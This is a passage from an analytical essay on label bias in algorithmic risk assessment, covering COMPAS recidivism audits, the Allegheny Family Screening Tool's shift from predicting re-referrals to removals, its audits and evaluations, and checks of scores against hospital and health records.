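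Another test fits a regression to the whole scale and checks whether race predicts rearrest among people with the same score. COMPAS could fail this test if 4% of white defendants had reoffended without a recorded rearrest, depending on those defendants' scores. At 7%, it would fail whatever their scores. Since 39% of white defendants had a recorded rearrest, the 7% figure would mean that police missed about 15% of white reoffenders and no Black ones, or that detection rates for the two groups differed by a similar proportion.

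### A miscalibration that may not exist

A small difference in detection can also make a well-calibrated tool look biased. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing gave Fogliato and colleagues data on people sentenced in the state's criminal courts from 2004 to 2006. The researchers had no access to the commission's tool, so they built one from the data and tested it on people whose records they had not used to build it.

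This tool clearly failed the calibration test. It overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest, since police rearrested them at a lower rate than Black offenders with the same score. The paper is inconsistent about this and in one passage calls the white risk *under*estimated. But the regression coefficient for white offenders is negative, which means fewer rearrests at a given score. The proposed explanation also makes sense only if the tool overestimated white risk, because counting hidden white recidivists would raise the white rate.

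Adding 1,001 of them was enough to make the tool pass. The test data included 31,607 white offenders, 13,552 of whom had a rearrest, so the hidden share would be

1,001 / (13,552 + 1,001) = 6.9%

of all white recidivists. Read as a relative difference, this is small. If police caught half of Black recidivists, they would need to catch roughly 47% of white ones.

Correcting the tool by lowering white offenders' scores to match their rearrest rate would widen the gap between Black and white scores. If the miscalibration arose entirely because white offenders were slightly less likely to be arrested when they reoffended, this correction would bias a tool that had been unbiased. But if police caught reoffenders in both groups equally often, the uncorrected scores would overestimate white offenders' risk.

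The optimisation put 879 of the 1,001 hidden recidivists in the top half of the score range, because the recorded rates differed most there. Missing 6.9% of white recidivists at random might not have the same effect.

### Possibilities and estimates

The analysis shows only that the recorded data do not rule out two possibilities: that 20 people with a COMPAS score of 8 reoffended without arrest, and that white and Black defendants in Broward County reoffended equally often. The data do not show that either is true, and none of these numbers is an estimate of how many people reoffended without arrest.

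Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are wide because they cover extreme cases. In simulations where the chance of being caught rose or fell smoothly with a person's risk, the hidden recidivists were always spread across scores on both sides of the cutoff. The researchers conclude that the worst cases are probably too pessimistic.

Narrower limits require more assumptions, and the answer then depends on them. The researchers used two existing methods to try to estimate, from the COMPAS data themselves, what share of reoffenders police had missed. Both methods assume that police catch all reoffenders within a racial group at the same rate. The first also assumes that at least one kind of defendant is certain to reoffend, and it estimated that police missed 12 to 18% of white reoffenders and 7 to 12% of Black reoffenders. The second instead adds the assumption that the recorded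 features determine exactly who reoffends, and its estimates were about 55% for white reoffenders and 43% for Black reoffenders.

Both methods suggest that police missed more white reoffenders, but the researchers attribute these results to false assumptions and weak models, and do not treat them as evidence about policing. When they used race-specific estimates of this kind to adjust the data for label bias, COMPAS still passed the regression test for calibration, but there is little reason to trust the adjustment.

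Assuming a constant detection rate makes an audit look far more informative. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, wrote software that finds such limits automatically, and checked that it reproduced the 2020 results for COMPAS. When they assumed that detection within each race depended only on whether a person reoffended, the limits on false positive rates and predictive value narrowed sharply, and the false negative rate took a single value, as in the worked audit. They warn that an unrealistic assumption like this creates false confidence, and advise auditors to start with few assumptions before adding more.

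They also tried the reverse of the usual assumption, that every label error is a false record of reoffending and no reoffender goes undetected. They consider this less realistic for COMPAS, but some labels do contain false records. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, and notes that a return to prison does not always mean that someone reoffended. An auditor of RisCanvi would have to allow for both false records and undetected reoffending.

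### When the hidden offenders are in the other group

The reanalysis of COMPAS assumes that all the extra hidden recidivists, people who reoffend without being arrested, are white. Evidence on drug offences supports that assumption, but for violent crime they could easily be Black. When police know about a violent incident, they are less likely to make an arrest if the offender is Black. It remains uncertain how many violent crimes police never learn about.

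Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, combined police files with a national survey of victims to account for crimes the police never learn about. They used 11,145 incidents from the survey to estimate how likely the police are to learn about a crime with given features. They then weighted each crime in the police files by one divided by that probability, so an assault that the police had a 50% chance of learning about counted as two.

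| Offence | Reached police, Black offender | Reached police, white offender | Led to arrest, Black offender | Led to arrest, white offender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence | 21% | 19% | 5% | 5% |
| Robbery | 55% | 51% | 9% | 17% |
| Aggravated assault | 63% | 60% | 25% | 34% |
| Simple assault | 47% | 45% | 18% | 22% |

The last two columns count all crimes, reported or not. Across the four offences, 17% of crimes by Black offenders and 21% of crimes by white offenders led to an arrest. Crimes by Black offenders are reported to the police slightly more often, but for simple assault the difference is far smaller than the roughly one-third needed to close the gap in arrest rates.

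The standard errors for robbery and assault in the two arrest columns are 3 to 5 percentage points, so the difference in arrests for simple assault could be due to chance. The figures for sex offences are too imprecise to be much use. After adjusting for the features of each crime, the researchers found a clear racial difference only for robbery, where the odds of arrest were 23% higher for white offenders. As in the earlier study of police files, the effect of race depended on which crimes the researchers included.

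Still, these figures could lead an auditor to the opposite conclusion about COMPAS. Suppose, for illustration, that the data recorded every white recidivist but only 17 of every 21 Black ones, and that being flagged did not affect detection. The Black false positive rate would fall from 45% to 36%, against 23% for white defendants, so the gap would shrink by nearly half. The predictive value of a flag would be 78% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, suggesting that COMPAS was too lenient towards Black defendants. The 17 and 21 are rates per crime, and ProPublica's label covers arrests of every kind, so this calculation is no better as an estimate than the one that assumes equal offending. But it does show that label bias can favour either side of the dispute.

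Label bias can also distort comparisons between people of the same race who commit different offences. Suppose two white men each have a 30% chance of committing one more offence, which would be a sexual assault for the first man and an aggravated assault for the second. By the rates in the table, their chances of rearrest are about 1.5% and 10%. Judged by rearrests, a tool that correctly gave them equal scores would seem to severely overestimate the first man's risk. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* raises the concern that tools trained on arrests may give sex offenders scores that are too low and encourage unwarranted leniency.

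### Measures that depend less on the label

Fawkes and colleagues looked beyond criminal justice at 14 data sets that researchers often use to test fairness methods. They judged that every data set had at least one of three problems (a proxy label, missing people or outcomes, or another policy that affected the outcome), that 69% had a proxy label, and that about 60% had all three problems. For each data set, they trained models to satisfy a fairness measure, then calculated how badly the models could violate it if some of the data were wrong.

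*Demographic parity*, which requires a tool to flag the same share of each group, was the most robust measure. Measures based on predictive value were the least robust, and those based on false positive and false negative rates were in between. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, reached a similar result mathematically for models trained on biased data. Demographic parity can still hold under some kinds of data error, while *equalised odds*, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates, is badly violated.

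In the worked audit, the tool flagged 500 people in each group, and no mistake about who reoffended can change that count. But the count doesn't measure whether the tool flagged the right people. If one group truly reoffends more than the other, equal flagging means either missing more reoffenders in the first group or flagging more people in the second who would not reoffend. Immunity to label errors is therefore a poor reason, by itself, to prefer demographic parity.

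The limits can be much wider when the same data have more than one problem. In census data on income, Fawkes and colleagues allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and up to 5% of people to be missing. In the worst case, a model trained to have equal error rates could then have the largest gap mathematically possible. Bail data usually have both wrong labels and missing outcomes, since judges detain some defendants.

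### Matching people on offences instead of arrests

Sensitivity analysis shows what might be true, but in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues tried to estimate the size of the problem from court records in Harris County, Texas. They calculated four scores for 10,000 people: the PSA scores for any new arrest and for a new violent arrest, Virginia's pretrial score (VPRAI), and OGRS3, a British reconviction scale.

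The researchers first compared Black and white people of the same sex and similar age who had similar numbers and types of arrests, as an ordinary audit might. The average scores differed little. They then repeated the comparison using estimated offences instead of arrests. As in their earlier analysis, they used arrest rates from national surveys to estimate how many offences the records missed, and assigned more of these to people with past arrests for the same kind of crime. The main results assume that people with arrest records committed all the estimated offences. If 10% of offences lead to arrest, a group with 100 arrests would therefore have committed 1,000 offences, 900 of them unrecorded. If the group committed only 80% of those 1,000 offences, it would have 700 unrecorded ones.

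The table shows how much higher Black people scored than the white people they were matched with, as a percentage of each tool's score range.

| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| VPRAI | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The gaps in the first column are almost certain to be small, because the tools calculate their scores mostly from official records and the comparison is between people with similar records. The second column comes closer to measuring what people usually want to know, which is whether two people who have done the same things get the same score. If police arrest one of them more often, a tool that counts records will probably give that person the higher score.

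The gaps are still modest. On the PSA's six-point scale, 7.1% of the range is about a third of a point. That is an average, though, and some people's scores will cross a boundary that changes their conditions of release.

These estimates depend on several assumptions that the researchers could not test with their data. The gaps between Black and white people persisted when the researchers varied the share of offences committed by people with arrest records and the strength of the link between past arrests and unrecorded offences. But they varied the weight on past arrests only from 1 to 10, and the earlier analysis by Zilka and colleagues gave mixed results for high scorers when the weight went up to 100. The surveys are also national, while policing in Harris County may be unusual. When the researchers multiplied the assumed arrest rates for Black people by five, the PSA gap for any new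 arrest doubled to 14.2%.

For Hispanic people, matching on estimated offences made little difference, and for two of the tools it slightly reduced the gap with white people. This is weak evidence that they face no such bias, because the victim survey had too few cases to estimate separate arrest rates for Hispanic offenders, so the researchers used the rates for white offenders for violent and property crimes. Hispanic people were also identified by surname in the court data, which came from a county where they are about 40% of residents.

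The study compares scores with estimated past offences, so it does not show how often people with each score later reoffended. A Black defendant and a white defendant with the same estimated history could still differ in future risk for reasons the matching leaves out. The results are stronger evidence that matching on arrests can hide a disparity than of the exact size of a tool's error.

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues recommend that auditors test tools locally and examine how arrest rates vary between neighbourhoods and groups. In Tennessee, for example, the share of simple assaults that lead to arrest is about half as large in Memphis as around Nashville, so a statewide audit could mistake a difference between cities for a difference between races. Checking each city separately would show that rearrest rates at the same score differ by place, but not whether people in Nashville reoffend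 more or police there catch more of those who do.

To separate those explanations, auditors need information about offending that does not come from the police. The researchers call for studies that follow the same people for years and record both their offences and their arrests. Such studies exist mainly for young people in a few places, including one of serious juvenile offenders in Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona. The researchers knew of no public data showing how unrecorded offences are distributed among adults with arrest records.

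## The Allegheny tool: from predicting new reports to predicting removals

Developers who find that a label is faulty can replace it. Allegheny County did this in late 2018, when it stopped using its hotline tool to predict new reports and kept only the prediction of removals.

### Which calls the tool scores

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as the state defines it. Hotline staff decide whether to investigate the other reports, most of which allege neglect. The tool scores both kinds, but staff use the score only for the second, which made up 85% of the reports analysed in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

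Before the tool, staff could look up a family's history in the county's linked databases but had little guidance on how to use that history. An older county page on the tool reports that staff were screening out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screening in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. If "risk" there means the model's own prediction, screeners were wrong by definition whenever they disagreed with the model.

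Version 2 of the tool uses child-welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records on the children and adults named in a referral. Version 1 also used public benefits records, which the developers dropped because the data had changed since they built the model. Unlike version 1, version 2 also uses the caller's allegations. The developers' statistical method kept 126 of 451 possible predictors.

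For each child, the model estimates the chance of a court-ordered removal within two years if staff screen the referral in. The software converts that chance to a score from 1 to 20 by rank. A score of 20 puts a child in the top 5% of the developers' test data, but fewer than half of the people with that score are removed, according to *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an American Civil Liberties Union audit of the tool. Staff see only the highest score among all the children on the referral.

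For the highest scores, staff see no number at all. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives the rules:

| Scores on the referral | Children's ages | What staff see | Default decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest is 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol" | Screen in |
| All are 12 or lower | All seven or older | "Low-risk protocol" | Screen out |
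| Anything else | Any | The highest score | None |

Supervisors can override either default. In an early study that the department describes, they overrode about a quarter of the defaults to investigate the highest-scoring calls, although the older county page says the county "must" investigate them. When version 2 launched, 24% of referrals met the high-risk rule and 4% met the low-risk rule, which was narrower then.

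### The version in use in 2026

In October 2026, the county's page on the tool showed that the tool was still in use but gave no version number. Rittenhouse and colleagues call version 3 the most recent, and the score cutoffs they give for the latest protocols match the department's 2024 rules. Rittenhouse and colleagues date version 3 to July 2019, but the ACLU uses that name for a model that came after the one running in July 2021.

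The current page says that the score estimates "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". The older page said that a higher score meant a greater chance of placement outside the home, and Rittenhouse and colleagues still described the model as predicting removal in 2026. The current page does not explain that the score measures harm only if removals measure harm.

### Why the developers dropped re-referral

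Version 1 combined two models. The placement model predicted whether a child would be removed within two years. The re-referral model predicted whether a child whose referral staff had screened out would be referred again within two years. Staff saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the referral. In an example from Vaithianathan and colleagues, the older of two children scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and the younger scores 7 and 11. Staff would have seen the 15, which reflected the older child's chance of being referred again. With the placement model alone, they would have seen a 12.

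Allegheny County introduced Version 2 in December 2018, according to its *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). This version uses only the placement model. The developers gave several reasons for the change. A high re-referral score could reflect a custody dispute or another situation in which people keep calling about the same issue. Reporting is also the most racially unequal step in the process, so a model of future reports tends to overrepresent Black children. Hotline staff were less convinced that calls with high re-referral scores needed investigating. When the developers compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral score added nothing to the placement score.

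The argument about custody disputes is convincing because it gives a mechanism for the error in the record. A father who calls five times about the same missed dinner creates five referrals, and a model trained on referrals will predict more calls about families like his.

The racial argument is weaker on its own, because some of the imbalance in reports could reflect real differences in harm. Removals also differ by race. In the data that Rittenhouse and colleagues used, about 5% of neglect referrals led to a child's removal within three months. Before the tool was introduced, the removal rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for referrals involving Black children than for those involving white children.

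The staff's reaction is also limited evidence, because hotline workers in the county do not normally find out what happens to the families they screen in or out.

### Is removal a better label?

Anyone can cause a re-referral by phoning in a report, but a removal requires an investigation and a court order. Judges are supposed to order a removal only when a child faces an unresolved, imminent threat. Removals should therefore include fewer false alarms than reports, and the harm behind them should be more serious on average.

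But the agency helps to produce this outcome, because its investigator collects the evidence and its staff decide whether to ask the court for a removal. If judges in Pittsburgh disagree with investigators as rarely as those in Michigan do, the court order is a weaker check on the agency than it may seem. And if investigators treat children at equal risk unequally, as the Michigan study found, a tool trained on their decisions will learn from that difference.

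Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that true rates of maltreatment may be impossible to determine. They consider it a valid concern that models like theirs "may be predicting the risk of institutionalized or system response" rather than the risk of harm itself. Version 2 predicts removals with an AUC of 76% (74% for Black children and 77% for other children), but this does not show how well it predicts harm. The developers used hospital records to address this concern.

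*Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities* (Ho and Burke, 2023), an Associated Press investigation, describes a removal that is hard to classify. Lauren and Andrew Hackney, who have developmental disabilities, took their baby daughter to a hospital in Pittsburgh after she stopped drinking her bottles. She was dehydrated and malnourished. Officials told the parents they had been negligent and took the girl into foster care, where she remained more than a year later. The parents' lawyer says that doctors have since diagnosed the girl with a disorder that can disrupt her sense of taste, and that she still struggled to eat in foster care. The county declined to discuss the case.

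In the training data, a case like this is a positive example, the same as the removal of a child whose parents starved her.

### How the score can affect the label

Investigators in Allegheny County never see the score, and they work in different offices from the hotline staff, so the score cannot directly influence an investigator's decision to remove a child. It can still affect which families are investigated, and hardly any child is removed without an investigation.

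The two-year window makes this more important. Suppose two children are in equal danger, and any investigation of either family has a 10% chance of ending in removal. Staff investigate both families now, and each family is reported once more within two years. One family scores 18, so staff investigate its second report 75% of the time. The other scores 14, so staff investigate its second report 30% of the time. The chance of removal within two years is about 17% for the first child and 13% for the second. The higher score would look justified even though the children were in equal danger.

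This did not affect the labels used to train version 2, because the developers followed those children only until the end of July 2016 and the county started using the tool in August. But anyone who retrains or tests the model on later records has to deal with outcomes that the tool helped to produce. The ACLU similarly asks how anyone can judge the tool's "errors" when it both predicts and influences the agency's actions.

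### The 2023 audit

The ACLU carried out its audit with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-governmental organisation. The county gave them records very similar to those used to train version 2, with about 800 variables. It also gave them the weights for several versions of the model and three months of data from early 2021, when the tool was in use. They mainly studied a slightly updated version 2. They examined choices that the developers had treated as technical and what each meant for families.

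One decision was to give a whole household the highest score of any child in it. The auditors imagine a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. If a caller is worried about the five-year-old, the county's policy still treats the family as high-risk because of the teenager's score.

Using the highest score among a family's children makes high scores more common overall. About 15% of individual scores are 18 or above. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of at least one such score (1 − 0.85³). Siblings share much of their family history, so the real increase is smaller.

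The policy also widened the racial gap. When the auditors looked at children individually, similar shares of Black and other children received each score, except at 1 and 20. When they applied the household rule to the 2010–14 records, it labeled 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. Even among households with the same number of children, Black households had higher scores on average.

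That gap shows that dropping the re-referral model did not remove the racial imbalance the developers were worried about, though the gap alone does not prove that the tool is biased.

The auditors also found that the developers measured accuracy by comparing each child's score with that child's outcome, although staff act on one score for the household. The auditors tried six combinations of scores and outcomes. The developers' method often made the tool look best, and some measures closer to actual use gave a lower AUC, more false positives and larger racial differences.

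The audit also examined the data. Some predictors record whether anyone in a household has ever appeared in a public database, however long ago.

| Ever recorded in | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| County jail | 65% | 40% |
| Public benefits | 97% | 80% |

Version 1 used the public benefits records, but version 2 does not. The jail variable counts anyone who has been held in jail, even if they were never convicted, so bias in arrests can affect predictions about children. Parents also cannot change these entries.

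The auditors then retrained the model without some of these predictors. Leaving out juvenile probation lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737, and the share of families with a probation record who were labelled high-risk fell by more than 10%. Leaving out the behavioural health data, the "ever" variables or all of these together changed the AUC by less than 0.01. The auditors also compared people whose records differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had used the county's behavioural health services. Those whose records showed such use scored up to three points higher.

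These results weaken the argument that the county needs every available record to make good predictions. But they cannot show whether the records help identify children in danger, because the retrained models were still predicting removals. If investigators are quicker to remove children from parents with a psychiatric history, that history will help predict removal even if it has nothing to do with harm. And if it does predict harm, testing a model on removals might not reveal how much.

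The title of HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* makes a stronger claim than the text, which finds only that the tool *could* be discriminating against parents with disabilities. The text also lists race among the factors that go into the score, but Rittenhouse and colleagues say that race is not a predictor.

### The county's reply

The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when the audit was published. The county did not answer Ho and Burke's detailed questions about the audit, but it defended the use of disability data. It said such data can be "predictive of the outcomes", that parents with disabilities may need extra support, and that children with disabilities are more likely to be abused or neglected.

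The first part of this defence depends on which outcome the county means. Traci LaLiberte, a specialist in disability and child welfare at the University of Minnesota, told Ho and Burke that people with disabilities are overrepresented in the child-welfare system, but there is no evidence they harm their children at higher rates. If she is right, a parent's disability predicts removal but not harm, and a tool trained on removals will overstate the danger to the children of disabled parents. The county's point about children with disabilities is a better reason to use some of the data, but it does not apply to a parent's diagnosis.

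The Allegheny County Department of Human Services answered critics more generally in its 2024 summary. It argued that the tool supports human judgement without replacing it, is a better guide than the checklists other agencies use, and has reduced racial disparities. It based the last claim partly on a 2023 draft of the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues.

### The 2026 evaluation

The finished study, which a journal accepted in May 2026, is the most detailed evidence on what happened after the county adopted the tool. But two of its three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract, still work with the county, and have interests in a data consulting company. They disclose these links, and other researchers can ask the county for the data.

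Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 neglect referrals from January 2010 to September 2019 and asked whether the racial gap in decisions changed once the tool was in use. In simplified form, they modelled the chance that staff screen in a referral as

a + b × Black + c × After + d × (Black × After),

where *Black* is 1 if any child on the referral is Black, and *After* is 1 if the referral came after the tool was introduced. The comparison group is referrals with at least one white child and no Black children. The number b is the racial gap before the tool, and d is the change in that gap.

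| | Gap before the tool (percentage points) | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 10.9 | −3.3 |
| Screened in, comparing similar referrals with the same score | 6.4 | −3.1 |
| Screened in, scores of 18 to 20 only | 9.2 | −6.0 |
| Removed within three months | 3.7 | −1.9 |
| Removed within three months, using abuse referrals as a control | 3.5 | −1.7 |

The main worry about a before-and-after comparison is that something else might have narrowed the gap at the same time. The last row checks for this. The county investigates every abuse referral whatever its score, so a general effort to treat families more equally should have narrowed the gap among those referrals too. The estimate hardly changed, but it is imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10% level. The same check is impossible for screening, because staff screen in all abuse referrals.

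The researchers think that much of the improvement came from the high-risk default, which leaves less room for individual judgement. Differences between individual hotline workers in how they treated Black and white families also shrank, which supports this explanation. The overall gap in screening fell sharply when the county introduced the tool and then partly returned, but the reduction among high-scoring referrals lasted.

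The county had publicised larger reductions. Its 2024 summary, based on the earlier draft, reported that the tool reduced the screening gap by 83% among the highest-risk referrals and the removal gap by 73% among investigated families. The published article reports that the screening gap fell by 65% among the highest-risk referrals and that the removal gap fell by about half among all neglect referrals.

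A separate evaluation from Stanford University, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), had similar findings. It compared about 31,000 children referred before the tool came into use with about 20,000 referred between October 2019 and March 2021. Racial differences generally narrowed, although some grew. The removal rate within 180 days fell by 2.7 percentage points for screened-in neglect referrals and 1.5 points for abuse referrals. The researchers warn that they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of other policy changes or the COVID-19 pandemic.

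Neither study shows that changing the label from re-referral to removal made the system fairer. For more than two-thirds of the post-introduction period that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied, the county used version 1, with its re-referral score. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince evaluated the removal-only model but compared it with having no tool.

The ACLU cites a study by Cheng and co-authors that seems to contradict these findings. It found that hotline workers' decisions produced smaller racial disparities than always following the tool would have. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the county never meant anyone to always follow the tool. Both results could be right, since workers with the tool may treat families more equally than either workers without it or the tool by itself would.

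### Why a smaller gap is not enough

The racial gap in screening can shrink whether decisions get better or worse. If the county tossed a coin to decide which calls to investigate, the gap would disappear, but the decisions would be unrelated to how much danger each child was in.

Before any statistical adjustment, the share of referrals that staff screened in fell by about 4 percentage points for Black families and by less than 1 point for white families. Between 2015 and 2019, the removal rate after neglect referrals fell by about 1.4 points for Black families and rose by about half a point for white families. Both changes in removal rates are improvements if investigators had been removing Black children who were safe and overlooking white children who were not, but the drop for Black families is a failure if the children who now stay at home are in danger.

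Rittenhouse and colleagues recognise this problem and try to test for it. False negatives, which they define as referrals that staff screened out but where the child was placed in foster care within six months, fell from 3.0% to 2.7% of referrals involving Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% of those involving white children. False positives, defined as referrals that staff screened in but where no placement followed, fell slightly for both groups overall but rose among the highest-scoring referrals. When they instead defined false positives by the lack of a substantiated allegation, the rate fell at every level of risk.

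But placement is also what the tool was trained to predict. If it does so reasonably well, it will help staff screen in more of the families whose children the agency would later remove, so false negatives of this kind should fall whether or not those children were in danger. The improvement is evidence that the tool predicts placements, as its developers intended.

A third test has the same limitation. The researchers adapted the method from the Michigan study to compare Black and white children with equal potential for future maltreatment. The gap in screening fell from about 9 or 10 percentage points to 6 or 7. But they measured future maltreatment by whether a child left at home would be placed in foster care within six months. They report similar results using future investigations, which also depend on someone calling the hotline.

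In a note, Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a false negative assumes that the agency removes only children who are maltreated. They say this is not always true, but argue that the tool is unlikely to affect how often removals are mistaken, so changes over time are still informative. Their argument is supported by the fact that investigators do not see the score. However, the tool does change which families investigators visit. If mistaken removals are more common with some families, such as those where a parent has a disability, sending investigators to more of those families would increase the share of removals that are mistaken.

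The study is still good evidence on the narrower question of whether the tool made racial disparities in Allegheny County worse than they had been when staff decided alone. The disparities shrank, though many critics had feared they would grow. Rittenhouse and colleagues caution that a tool without a default decision, or one in a different place, might not have the same effect.

### New York City's choice of outcome

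New York City's child-protection agency, the Administration for Children's Services, chose a different outcome to predict. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), drawing on a 2025 investigation by The Markup, reports that the agency has used a predictive model since 2018, with 279 variables and based on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. The agency says its algorithms only help decide which cases staff should review.

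Severe harm is closer to what both agencies want to prevent than removal is. A model trained to predict severe harm would not learn from investigators' decisions to remove children, and it would have no label bias as long as such harm was equally likely to be recorded in every kind of family.

That condition is easier to meet for a fractured skull than for neglect, because the child will probably end up in hospital. But someone has to decide whether a parent caused the injury, and the hospital studies found that doctors look for abuse more readily in Black children. If the agency's own findings determine which injuries count as severe harm, the label also depends on its investigators' judgment. Severe harm is also rare, so developers have fewer cases to train a model on. And a model that predicts severe harm may miss children who suffer from years of less dramatic neglect.

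The predictors have caused more controversy than the outcome. They include the mother's age, the family's neighbourhood, whether a parent was abused as a child, and past contact with the agency, even when the agency found nothing wrong. Defector argues that these predictors penalise families for being poor or Black. People could object to judging parents by where they live even if the label were accurate.

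The agency's technical audit of the model "found substantial variation across race/ethnic groups". The agency attributes only part of this variation to real differences between the groups.

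## Checking scores against harm the agency does not record

An agency that chooses a better label still depends on its own records, but researchers can compare a finished tool's scores with an outcome that another institution measures. This is called external validation. If a tool trained on removals gives high scores to children who later arrive at hospital with serious injuries, its scores probably reflect danger to the child as well as caseworkers' decisions. The comparison is informative only if the second record does not share the errors of the first. Comparing predicted removals with substantiated reports would show little, because the same investigators produce both.

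### The health-care test

This method's clearest success is in health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital used a commercial tool to choose patients for a programme that gives people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. It automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The tool predicted each patient's medical costs as a proxy for how much care they would need, and did not use race.

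The tool predicted costs about equally well for both races. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. Those measures do not depend on what anyone spent on the patient.

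The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three models on the same data, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

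| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group. The tool's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

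Illness was a good outcome for this test because it is close to what the programme was meant to address. The most likely error in measuring it, undiagnosed illness among Black patients, would also make the bias look smaller than it is.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested calibration with illness as the outcome, comparing how sick Black and white patients were at the same score. Showing that sicker patients tend to score higher would have been much easier, but a biased tool could have passed that test. Even with the researchers' own cost model, the 3% of patients with the highest scores had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, three and a half times their share of the sample.

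### Scores and injuries in Allegheny County

To test version 1 of Allegheny County's hotline tool, its developers matched 64,371 children named in reports between 2010 and 2016 with records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Allegheny County reports that about a quarter of the children had visited the hospital's emergency department or stayed at the hospital. Children with the top placement score of 20 were 17 times as likely as children with a score of 1 to have a visit for a physical assault (3.14% against 0.18%), but only 1.4 times as likely to have one for an accidental fall (5.25% against 3.79%).

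This comparison used each child's highest score from any referral and counted hospital visits at any time, so an injury could have caused the referral that produced the score. The developers therefore also looked at referrals in the two years before a visit. In that check, the average score was 15.0 for children who later came to hospital after an assault and 12.0 for those who came after a fall, so referrals caused by injuries are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

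For version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues counted hospital visits after a referral. They compared high-risk referrals (a score of 18 or more and a child aged 16 or younger) with all others and reported the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.73 means that the odds of a visit, p / (1 − p) where p is the probability of a visit, were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after any other.

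| Reason for the visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Vaithianathan and colleagues included cancer as a check because parents do not cause it. A link between cancer and the score would suggest that something other than maltreatment connects high scores with hospital visits. They write that they see no strong correlation, and conclude that the tool identifies "children at risk of abuse-related injuries only". But among children who were not Black, the odds ratio for cancer was slightly higher than the one for abusive injury.

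That result could be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.16 to 2.43, and the 82,211 records in the analysis cover only 46,507 children, so one child with cancer and several referrals could be counted several times. Even so, the check failed for one of the two groups.

In both groups, the odds ratios are also lower for abusive injuries than for injuries of any kind. If the score mainly measured the risk of maltreatment, it should be more strongly linked to abusive injuries.

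A later study by some of the same researchers, published in JAMA Pediatrics in 2020, found the pattern they expected. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Using maltreatment to predict hospitalization for injury rate* (2020) summarises the results for 47,305 children. The researchers compared the 5% with the highest scores with the half with the lowest. The rate of visits for any injury was 14.5 in the first group and 4.9 in the second, and the rate for abusive injuries was 2.0 and 0.2. They found no link with cancer. (These rates are per 100 children. Contemporary Pediatrics gives them per 1,000 by mistake.)

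Comparing the two ends of the scale produces larger ratios than comparing about a quarter of referrals with the rest. This difference does not explain why abusive injuries had the stronger link in 2020 and the weaker one in 2019.

### From injuries to harm

Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) draws the conclusion that the developers hoped for. It argues that the county really wanted to predict harm, that removal was only a proxy for it, and that the hospital results show the tool can predict harm too. That conclusion needs several premises:

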